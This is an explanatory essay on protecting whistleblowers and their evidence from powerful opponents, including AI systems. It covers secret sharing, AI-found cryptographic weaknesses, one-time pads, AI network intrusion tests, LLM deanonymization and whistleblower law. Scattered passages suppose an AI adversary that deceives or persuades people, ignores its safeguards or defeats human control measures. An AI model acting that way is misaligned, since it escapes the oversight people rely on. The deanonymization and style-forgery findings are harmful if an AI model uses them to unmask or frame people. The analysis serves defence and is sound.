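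Testing whether a network like SafeBox protects journalists would require a large study. If attackers kill 1 percent of threatened journalists each year and joining halves that risk, a standard study would need to follow about 4,700 members and as many similar non-members for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Journalists who join are also likely to be in more danger than those who don't, so an effective network could look useless.

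The known cases are also unrepresentative. A firm that quietly gives in to an employee has every reason to hide it, so some successes are probably missing. Some failures are probably missing too, because an opponent found every copy of the material before anyone else had heard of the threat. It is hard to say which omission matters more.

What opponents did when they knew about a threat is better evidence of whether the threat worked than the absence of an attack. Ecuador changed how it removed Assange, and the CIA discussed violence despite reportedly believing that a killing would release more files. The threats may have made these opponents somewhat more cautious, but neither example shows a government giving up something it wanted because it feared disclosure.

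The evidence that information can survive is much stronger. The Guardian's reporting and Moreno's investigations continued because people in other countries had the material. But a well-meaning insider can destroy material that a hostile agency would want gone. By most accounts, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, left with more than 3,500 unpublished submissions. He said in 2011 that he had destroyed the files to protect the sources.

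Assange's survival should not reassure people much if they face an AI system, because the system might have no lawyers or allies who would object to a kidnapping.

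## What can a far more capable opponent break, and what can it not?

No one is publicly known to have broken the encryption on the WikiLeaks insurance files, and the diplomatic cables came out because a book printed the passphrase. But an AI system might find mathematics that human codebreakers have missed. That could weaken most codes, which are safe because breaking them would take too long, but a few codes are safe however much computing power the opponent has.

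### Codes that rest on a hard calculation

RSA encryption, introduced in 1977, is safe only while it stays hard to work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the result is very difficult, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. Anyone can split 77 into 7 and 11, but a typical modern RSA key contains a number with more than 600 digits.

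Nobody has proved that splitting the large numbers used in RSA encryption into their prime factors must take a long time. Cryptographers trust RSA because people have searched for a shortcut for decades and published none that works well enough on today's computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a shortcut for quantum computers, though nobody is known to have built one large enough to use it. Cryptographers have since designed post-quantum codes based on calculations they expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

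Experts' failure to break a scheme is less reassuring when the opponent is an AI system. HAWK was a post-quantum digital signature scheme that NIST, the American standards agency, was considering as a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that a researcher developed with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours to find the attack. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme.

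The same model made less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher for data. It attacked a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that no system in use is affected.

AI has also helped people attack short RSA keys. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit challenge number. This took ten days and about as much computing as a single graphics chip could do in 30 years. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, the agents and cryptographers working with them found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an old version that some equipment still uses.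 Kovacs adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks.

A more serious warning followed in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. Three American agencies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from outside experts, several of whom suspect elliptic-curve cryptography, which together with RSA provides most of the web's security.

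Anthropic and OpenAI say these weaknesses "have always existed", so somebody else may have found them first. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found them. People who rely on a code usually can't tell when an opponent has broken it, so they may still believe they have leverage after losing it.

For the employee with the falsified safety test, the worst result of a broken code might be forged signatures. An opponent that could calculate her private key from the public one could forge her check-ins without touching her phone. It could also read any shares she had sent by email. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. Switching to a better code does not protect messages the opponent has already recorded.

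Breaking a cipher doesn't delete the encrypted data. Thousands of people may still have the WikiLeaks insurance file. If its cipher were broken, some of them could read it, so the result would be a false release rather than suppression.

One precaution is to encrypt everything twice, using codes with different mathematical foundations. If each code has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, recommends such combinations. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack is useless against the standards themselves for now, because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but CIRG expects people to improve it.

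### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a list of random letters or numbers that the sender and receiver share in advance and use once. It stays secure against unlimited computing power. Suppose the employee wants to tell a colleague the result of the brake test, which is FAIL. They met last month, and each kept a copy of the random letters QCXJ.

1. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. FAIL becomes 5, 0, 8, 11 and QCXJ becomes 16, 2, 23, 9.
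2. She adds the two lists, going back to 0 after 25, and gets 21, 2, 5, 20. She sends these as VCFU.
3. Her colleague subtracts QCXJ and reads FAIL. Both of them then destroy the pad.

An opponent that intercepts VCFU can try all 456,976 possible four-letter pads, but it will find every possible four-letter message exactly once. The pad QCXJ gives FAIL, and the pad GCNC gives PASS. The intercepted letters don't make either message more likely than the other. Shamir's scheme is safe for the same reason, and the pad and the coded message are in effect the two shares of a 2-of-2 secret.

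The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that any code with this guarantee needs a key at least as long as the message. The key must also be random and used only once. If the employee later reuses QCXJ to encrypt PASS, she sends FCPB. Both coded messages then have C in second place, so the opponent can tell that the original messages have the same second letter. It can also remove the pad altogether by subtracting one coded message from the other. The Soviet Union reused some of its pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

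The pad's length is no longer much of a problem, since a cheap memory stick can hold enough random data for years of messages. Delivery is harder because somebody has to carry the pad by hand, and a thief who copies it on the way can read every message encrypted with it. An opponent that controls the computer on which the employee types her messages can read them too.

A one-time pad also doesn't stop an opponent from changing the message. A firm that already knows the test result can add 10, 0, 10 and 7 to the letters VCFU as they pass through its network. The letters become FCPB, which the colleague decrypts as PASS. The sender can guard against this by adding a check value that depends on further secret random numbers. In some versions, the chance of forging the check value stays tiny however much computing power the opponent has.

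No code protects against suppression. If the opponent destroys the colleague's pad before she reads the message, and the employee has no copy, no one can decrypt VCFU.

### Can physical limits hold back a superintelligence?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that limits like these could help people defend themselves even against a far more intelligent AI system. The essay summarises their 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation. In their scenario, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message while an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it.

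Vermeer and Heitzenrater make their AI attacker, AIvan, more capable at each step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline and shielding their equipment with Faraday cages, which block radio signals. They then adopt post-quantum codes and finally a one-time pad made from true randomness. With each added layer, the attack takes more resources and is more likely to be noticed.

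AIvan could also try to persuade Alice or Bob to give up the secret. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may fail and may give the attacker away, and that rules requiring several people to agree make persuasion harder. They hypothesize that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack, but they don't expect perfect protection.

Delay can help the employee more than it helps Alice. Alice's message may have to stay secret for decades, but the employee's shares only have to survive until her switch releases them. In the earlier example of a dead man's switch that waits for two missed check-ins, an opponent with a 60 percent chance of disabling each remaining holder every week would concede at most 16, while one with a 30 percent chance would concede up to 89. Defences that only halve the opponent's weekly chance could therefore restore most of the employee's leverage.

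The chance of detection also helps the holders if they agree to release the evidence when they notice an attack on any of them. With a 3-of-9 scheme, the opponent has to disable seven holders. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being noticed, the opponent has only a 48 percent chance of disabling all seven unnoticed. But ordinary criminals also break into phones, so this rule would increase the risk of a false release.

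However, AIvan wants to read a message. If an opponent instead wants to suppress a message, requiring more people to agree to its release makes suppression easier, because the opponent then has to persuade fewer people to refuse.

Critics of the RAND argument reply that people already get past defences of this kind. Stuxnet reached equipment at Natanz that had no internet connection. Snowden, a single contractor, took a large archive from one of the world's most secretive agencies. A Faraday cage doesn't stop someone from carrying data in or out on a memory stick.

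The critics also object that new defences take years to deploy, while AI systems improve within months. The American timetable for adopting post-quantum cryptography supports this objection. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

The Stuxnet and Snowden cases show that attackers can bypass encryption, but neither involved breaking a one-time pad, so they are not evidence against the mathematics. The objection about time is weaker for a small scheme than for a whole country. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, and nine holders could probably replace their software in a weekend.

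The RAND argument therefore seems more convincing for a few people guarding one key than for power grids and hospitals. No one knows how long even a small group could delay a superintelligence, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater say their hypothesis still needs to be tested.

### Breaking into computers

An opponent that can't calculate a key may still be able to steal it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this kind of ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's design had gone through a security review and that the testers had not planted a way in.

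OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

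The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. But a state agency with its own copy of a model could remove the safeguards, and an AI system pursuing its own goals might ignore them. Without a security team, the test also couldn't show how often a model would be caught, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument depends on that rate.

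A few months earlier, the security firm Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and concluded, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that the model could endanger real systems but had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target. Zero Energy was also a hardened network, though the two tests are hard to compare directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

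A holder's laptop is probably an easier target than a reviewed company network. Even if breaking into each laptop cost $50, an opponent that knew who the nine holders were could attack all of them for $450.

Ordinary precautions still help. The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) recommends measures such as installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The agency says it has validated them against attack plans written by AI, but warns that they don't cover every kind of attack.

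AI can also help defenders by proving that a program lacks certain flaws. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, which would let people verify far more software. They can trust the proofs even though AI systems make mistakes, because a small checking program rejects any proof with an invalid step.

A valid proof that software has a certain security property holds against any opponent, however capable. But somebody has to think to state that property, and the proof assumes that the chip works as described. A phone also runs millions of lines of unverified code, and the opponent needs only one serious flaw. The holders would do better to keep their shares on a simple device that does nothing else, because a short program is much easier to verify completely.

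### One flaw in every device

Splitting a secret works well when the opponent has to defeat each holder separately. In the 3-of-9 example, an opponent with a 20 percent chance of controlling each share had only a 0.03 percent chance of suppressing the secret. But if all nine holders keep their shares in the same app, a single flaw could let the opponent erase every share at once. If the opponent has a 10 percent chance of finding such a flaw, its chance of suppressing the secret rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or about 10 percent.

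Adding holders doesn't solve this if they all use the same app. With a thousand holders, the opponent would still have a 10 percent chance of erasing every share. The League of Entropy's 18 member organisations had the same problem when their shared software contained a serious flaw for eight months.

The holders can instead use different devices, or keep some shares on paper. The table shows the opponent's chance of suppressing the secret under several arrangements. In the first column of results, the opponent has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in each kind of device, and in the second the chance is 80 percent. Every share, including those on paper, also has the original 20 percent chance of falling to theft, bribery or some other attack on its holder.

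| How the nine holders keep their shares | Suppressed if flaws are rare (10%) | Suppressed if flaws are common (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same kind of device | 10% | 80% |
| Three kinds of device, three holders each | 1.9% | 70% |
| Nine different kinds of device | 0.3% | 84% |
| Six on the same kind of device, three on paper | 4.9% | 39% |
| Four on the same kind of device, five on paper | 0.6% | 5% |
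| All on paper | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Using different kinds of device works very well against an opponent that seldom finds a fatal flaw. It barely helps against one that usually does, and nine kinds are slightly worse than one. With nine kinds, the opponent can expect to find flaws in about seven, whereas with one kind there is at least a 20 percent chance that every device is sound. Real devices are also less varied than their brands, because competing products often contain the same chips and open-source code.

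Paper is useful against both opponents because neither can attack it through a software flaw. If five shares are on paper, an opponent that has erased the four electronic ones still has to find three sheets in three different places. A share of a typical encryption key is only 64 characters long, so it fits on a card. The holders can keep electronic copies of the encrypted evidence.

How safe the paper is depends on who wants it. A police force can search nine homes on the same morning, but an AI system without a body would have to hire, deceive or persuade somebody to open each drawer, or control a robot that could. Each of those steps takes time and might alert a holder. The 20 percent risk in the table could therefore be too low for a state and too high for an AI system, at least while the system has few people or machines working for it.

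Offline storage can also slow the release. Somebody has to tell the holders that the employee has missed her check-ins, and the holders then have to bring their cards together. While they arrange a meeting, the opponent can keep looking for them.

When the holders meet, they have to type their shares of the key into a computer. An opponent that controls the computer can copy the key and replace the evidence with a doctored version before anyone else sees it. The holders would be safer using two laptops of different makes that have never been online, each with its own copy of the encrypted files, and comparing the results before they publish.

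## Can a whistleblower stay unidentified?

Offline laptops may keep the evidence safe, but they don't hide the employee who collected it. If her firm identifies her, it can dismiss her, bribe her or look among her friends for others who hold copies. Laws against retaliation may help her only after the harm has begun. Encryption conceals what she writes to a journalist, but the firm can still ask who knew that the brake test had failed, whose writing resembles the leaked letter, and who was in the building when the file was copied.

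Staying hidden also limits what she can bargain for. The firm can't promise to keep her on if it doesn't know who she is. She can only demand things that don't depend on her identity, such as repeating the test or not dismissing anyone from the brake team.

### A handful of suspects

Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues set out to find better technology for leaking documents to journalists, but came to think that technology was a small part of the problem (*Snitches Get Stitches*, 2020). Snowden could hide among tens of thousands of technical staff at the NSA. But in most of the cases the researchers read from a British whistleblowing charity, only a few people had known the facts, and sometimes only one.

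The tools used to leak a document can narrow the list of suspects further. If six people have access to the document and only one of them uses the messaging app Signal, suspicion falls on her. Using Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits, can also draw suspicion if the firm monitors its own network and sees who connects to Tor. Printers may leave identifying marks on paper, and the US Postal Service records where mail comes from and where it goes. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found that newspapers' advice to sources explained little of this. They suggest that a newspaper that wants its sources to use special software should build it into every copy of its ordinary app, so that having the software doesn't mark someone as a source.

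Weak clues can be enough to identify a whistleblower when there are few suspects. Suppose the firm at first suspects everyone who knew about the test equally. The style of the leaked letter then makes the employee ten times as likely as any one colleague to be the source, and her working late that evening independently makes her five times as likely. Together, the two clues make her fifty times as likely.

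| People who knew | Suspicion of her at first | After the style clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 67% | 91% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 20% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A court might want more than 56 percent. A manager deciding whom to leave out of the next meeting probably doesn't.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also model leaking as a game in which the boss's ally searches for the source only if the search is worth the effort. They recommend increasing the effort required, but AI has since made part of the search very easy.

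### What her writing gives away

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could find the person behind an online pseudonym. They needed people whose real names they could check, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The test had three steps:

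1. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile covering work, interests, location and so on.
2. The researchers had names, web addresses and other direct identifiers removed from the profile.
3. An agent with web search looked for a matching person, compared the evidence, and either gave a name or abstained.

The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so an opponent could investigate 10,000 accounts for at most $40,000.

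Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier targets than most, because people who link their forum account to their CV may not care much about anonymity. A second test used partly redacted interviews in which scientists had told Anthropic how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research. It appeared to identify nine correctly and got two wrong, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

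Later tests gave mixed results. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people. The best systems identified the person in about 48 percent of them. But these people had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they too were easy to look up. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They had no list of true identities, so they may have missed some matches.

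In November, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model may not need to search to identify a writer. The researchers asked models to name the writer of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55 percent of cases.

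Such recognition depends on how much of a person's writing the model was trained on. Fable 5.2 identified 69 percent of Reddit comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of those by people who had not posted there. An engineer who has published nothing is therefore fairly safe from being identified by a model that relies only on its training data.

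A whistleblower is less safe from her employer, which has years of her emails and a short list of suspects. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that collects writing samples from each candidate and compares their style with an anonymous text. A shorter list also makes identification easier. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, they found 55 percent of the accounts among 89,000 candidates and 68 percent among 1,000, with nine in ten matches correct in both cases.

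If a whistleblower at an AI company asks the company's own chatbot for advice, the company could also identify her from her wording, even if she sends her questions through a service that hides who is asking. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), the researchers matched anonymous conversations to known users. They recognised 50 to 75 percent of users in a group of about 30 in at least one conversation, and up to 10 percent in groups of 500 to 1,500.

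An AI system may even identify a whistleblower while doing an unrelated task. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents doing harmless tasks sometimes worked out a person's real identity from scattered details, without anyone asking them to. An assistant that summarises a firm's email might identify a leaker in the same way.

### Disguising the text

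Having an AI model rewrite the letter can make the whistleblower harder to identify. Desai and colleagues tried this on a smaller set of private peer reviews, and the share that two models could attribute fell from about 41 to 15 percent. For Reddit comments, one model's success rate fell only from 17 to 10 percent. Rewriting changes the style but keeps the content, which could still identify the whistleblower if only six people knew it.

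Removing names does little to prevent identification. After Wen and Li masked names in a sample of interviews that AI could identify, at least one of their models still identified 85 percent of them. Replacing revealing facts with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a method that masks the revealing passages, rebuilds the text around them, and tests each version against an AI attacker before choosing one. This led to fewer identifications than the other rewriting methods in the paper's comparison, not counting those that add random changes to meet a formal privacy guarantee.

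All these defences make it harder for a journalist to check the whistleblower's story, which requires specific facts. False details could also discredit it. She might do best to write as little as possible and send only the document, provided her copy isn't subtly different from everyone else's. The journalist could then describe the document without printing it.

A whistleblower can't count on AI models refusing to help her employer identify her. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused on fewer than 2 percent of texts, and the other models refused even less often. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, correct identifications fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. The instruction may protect her from a curious colleague, but it would not stop an AI working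 against her from using what it had found.

Identifying a leaker by writing style may put the blame on an innocent colleague. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45 percent of the 166 users whom the model knew well and could already recognise, it attributed at least one of two fakes to the imitated user. A leaker could write her letter in a colleague's style, and a firm that trusted the match would dismiss the wrong person.

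### When an audit points to the source

Suppose the employee avoids journalists and reports the brake test to a regulator in confidence. Two weeks later, inspectors arrive. The firm hasn't seen her report, but it knows that only six people could have prompted the inspection.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that auditors choose their targets partly at random, so that any audit might have happened without a report. They assume the worst case, in which the firm is unsure only whether one particular report exists. It knows about every other report and exactly how the auditor chooses.

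The auditor fixes a number δ (delta), which limits how much a whistleblower's report can change the pattern of audits. For any test the firm applies to the pattern, the chance of a result indicating that she reported is at most δ higher if she did than if she did not. Richter and Kusner prove that watching the audits then adds at most δ/2 to the firm's chance of correctly guessing whether she reported. If δ is 0.1 and the firm began with even odds, it will guess right at most 55 percent of the time.

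The simplest way to add randomness is to ignore the reports with some probability and pick a target by lot, and otherwise to audit the target with the most reports. With ten firms and no reports, each firm has a 10 percent chance of an audit. A single report is allowed to raise a firm's chance by at most δ, here 10 percentage points, which takes it to 20 percent. Because the method depends only on which firm has the most reports, a hundred reports would give the same 20 percent. It therefore picks the wrong firm at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for picking entirely by lot.

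Richter and Kusner add the randomness to the counts instead:

1. The auditor counts the reports about each firm since that firm's last audit.
2. She adds a random number, positive or negative, to each count.
3. She audits the firm with the highest total.
4. She sets that firm's count back to zero and starts again with fresh random numbers.

The random numbers are large enough to hide one report but not a big pile of them. For a single audit with δ at 0.1, their formula calls for random numbers with a standard deviation of about four reports. If nine of the ten firms have no reports at all, the two methods compare as follows:

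| Reports about the tenth firm | Simple random choice audits another firm | Noisy counting audits another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 80% | 86% |
| 5 | at least 80% | 57% |
| 10 | at least 80% | 19% |
| 20 | at least 80% | 0.2% |

Noisy counting works well for wrongdoing that many people see, such as a bank pressuring all its branches to mis-sell insurance. It does little for an employee who is the only one willing to report, because the randomness that hides her report also makes it unlikely to trigger an audit. Hiding reports across a year of monthly audits takes even more randomness, with a standard deviation of five to seven reports.

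If she files five reports, the limit on what the firm can learn about her rises from 5 percentage points to 25. The limit is also an average over all possible outcomes, so the firm can learn more than that when an audit takes place. For example, under the simple method with no other reports, the firm has a 20 percent chance of being audited if she reported and a 10 percent chance if she did not. If the firm initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that she had reported, an audit raises that to 67 percent.

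The guarantee covers only what the firm can infer from the choice of targets. Richter and Kusner assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret and that the firm can't see anyone submitting them. They warn that the guarantee doesn't cover leaked access logs or an audit with too narrow a scope. If the inspectors ask for the brake test on their first morning, for example, randomness in choosing the firm won't protect the whistleblower. It also won't help against an opponent that can break into the regulator's computers and read the report. The method has so far run only in simulations, because Richter and Kusner could not obtain data from real audits.

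### Speaking together

Some whistleblowers are safer giving up anonymity if enough others do so at the same time. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had paid off at least eight women who accused him of sexual harassment. Dozens more then came forward because they now had some chance of being taken seriously. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues point out that this did not depend on any new encryption.

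An information escrow is meant to reduce the risk of being the first to make an allegation. It stores the allegation privately and releases it only under conditions set in advance, such as a second person making a matching allegation. The employee could leave a sealed statement that the escrow opens only if two colleagues leave statements about the same brake test.

In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) credits the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic with the escrow idea and extends it to public statements. Under what Cashman calls a Social Assurance Contract, people privately sign an exact statement. If the number of signatures reaches a threshold, say 200, an administrator publishes all the names at once. Otherwise, the administrator destroys the list and publishes nothing.

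The contract addresses a problem that a survey can't solve. Two hundred employees may all be willing to speak if the others do, but stay silent because they expect the others to stay silent. Employees can learn from a survey that they agree, but the first to speak would still be alone.

Cashman's model measures how favourable conditions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people, the vanguard, take part whatever the others do. In better conditions, both the vanguard and the number of undecided people who might join are larger. Nobody sees the conditions exactly, but everyone has a good private estimate.

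In the main example, each undecided person gains 0.4 from being named and loses 1 minus the share of the population named with her. She therefore benefits overall only if at least 60 percent of the population is named. A borderline person doesn't know what share of the other undecided people will join, and the model assumes she considers every share equally likely.

If people speak openly, the borderline between speaking and staying silent for the undecided is 0.643. At that point, the group would range from 49 percent of the population, if only the vanguard spoke, to 71 percent, if everyone available did. The average is 60 percent, which makes the expected gain from speaking equal to the expected loss. In worse conditions, the undecided stay silent.

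The contract publishes names only if turnout reaches 60 percent, so she is never named in too small a group. But signing takes 0.02 in effort whether or not the names are published. She now breaks even at 0.618, where about 42 percent of turnout levels lead to publication. People will therefore come forward in slightly worse conditions under the contract than they would through open speech. Cashman chose these numbers as an illustration, and they are not evidence of how much a real contract would help.

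The advantage disappears if the vanguard can already reach the threshold alone, since the contract then only adds the effort of signing. It also disappears if a larger group is no safer than a small one. Cashman expects larger groups to be safer where retaliation takes up managers' time and attention and where punishing many people is conspicuous. An opponent with AI could prepare 200 disciplinary cases overnight, so the time needed to prepare them would no longer protect anyone. Dismissing 200 people would still leave a firm short of staff, at least until it can replace them with machines.

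The companion paper, *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), counts a member as protected by a group if speaking with the group is at least as good for her as staying silent, even if she suffers retaliation.

A contract for the brake test might never get started. The argument requires a vanguard, a group that could reach the threshold alone in the best conditions, because otherwise nobody can be confident that signing is worthwhile. Cashman suggests that people who have legal protection or have already spoken publicly could form this group, but there may be no such people among the only six who know.

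### Infiltrators and dishonest administrators

A loyal employee can sign the statement in bad faith and recant as soon as the names appear. If 200 people have to stand by the statement for the group to be safe, and up to 30 signers might recant, the threshold should be 230. If 50 signers are certain not to recant and up to a quarter of the others might, the threshold should be 250. Both calculations require a reliable limit on how many will recant. That limit is hard to estimate because an opponent that is very good at persuasion could also get sincere signers to recant after publication.

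A dishonest administrator is more dangerous, because the contract may be a trap for collecting names. Signers would then face retaliation without the protection of a public group. In another of Cashman's examples, the contract is better than speaking openly only if signers think the administrator is more than about 96 percent likely to be honest. The threshold is that high because the harm from a leak is large and the contract's advantage is fairly small.

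Cashman therefore outlines a version that divides the administrator's job. A registrar checks who is eligible, a separate service collects encrypted signatures, and several trustees each hold a share of the key. The number of signatures needed for publication is chosen separately from the number of trustees needed to open the list. As with any split secret, the list can leak before it has enough signatures if enough trustees are corrupt, or stay sealed after it has them if enough trustees refuse to open it. Researchers have built prototypes of similar escrows, but Cashman's combined design still needs to be built and audited.

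Even a perfectly secret list of signatures doesn't hide the campaign itself. If the firm learns that a campaign has failed, it knows that some of its staff have a grievance and can start looking for them. Encryption hides the contents of a signature but not the fact that someone contacted the collection service, so Cashman suggests grouping submissions, delaying them or routing them through intermediaries. The organiser also has to invite people before knowing who will tell the firm.

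## Do legal channels in several countries protect disclosure?

Once the firm works out who reported the brake test, the employee's main protection is the law. A legal channel also lets her report to a body that can investigate. Unlike a newspaper, the AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, can make a company hand over its test records. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures since 2 August. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

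If a company only has to keep a leak out of the newspapers, it can protect itself by destroying every leaked copy. But if a regulator learns where to look from one surviving page, it can demand the originals. To keep the secret, the company then has to falsify its own records too, and more of its staff will know about it.

The law can also penalise retaliation. This matters when an employee will report the test however the firm treats her, because the firm then has no other reason to treat her well. Suppose dismissing her is worth $300,000 to the firm because it frightens her colleagues into silence, and losing a retaliation case would cost it $500,000. If she has a 40 percent chance of winning, the firm expects to lose $200,000 and dismisses her. At 70 percent, it expects to lose $350,000 and keeps her on. Rules about who has to prove what affect her chance of winning, so they can matter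 as much as the size of the award.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for national whistleblower laws. From August 2026, Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) applies the Directive to breaches of that Act.

In the United States, California's SB 53 (2025) protects some staff of companies that train the largest AI models. Illinois copied much of it in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed its whistleblower section. AI staff there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill.

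| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Employer, national authority or EU body; sometimes the public | Compensation; employer must justify the harm |
| California | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authority, certain people in the company | Lawsuit, early court orders, lawyers' fees |
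| Illinois (from 2027) | The same group; other employees under an older law | Catastrophic risk; breaches of the Illinois act | As in California, plus the state emergency agency | Lawsuit under the older law |
| New York (general law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Lawsuit |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

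Of these, only the Directive sets out when a whistleblower may go public. She may do so if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may also do so at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. This last exception could apply to an employee whose opponent is searching for her copies of the evidence.

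A dead man's switch that publishes automatically can't check whether any of these conditions is met. A switch that sends the file to a regulator would be legally safer for her. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an inbox where the office can ask the sender questions. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days.

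The Directive also covers facilitators, meaning people who help with a report in a work-related context. A colleague who keeps a share of her key might qualify, but her sister probably would not, unless the firm could retaliate against the sister at work.

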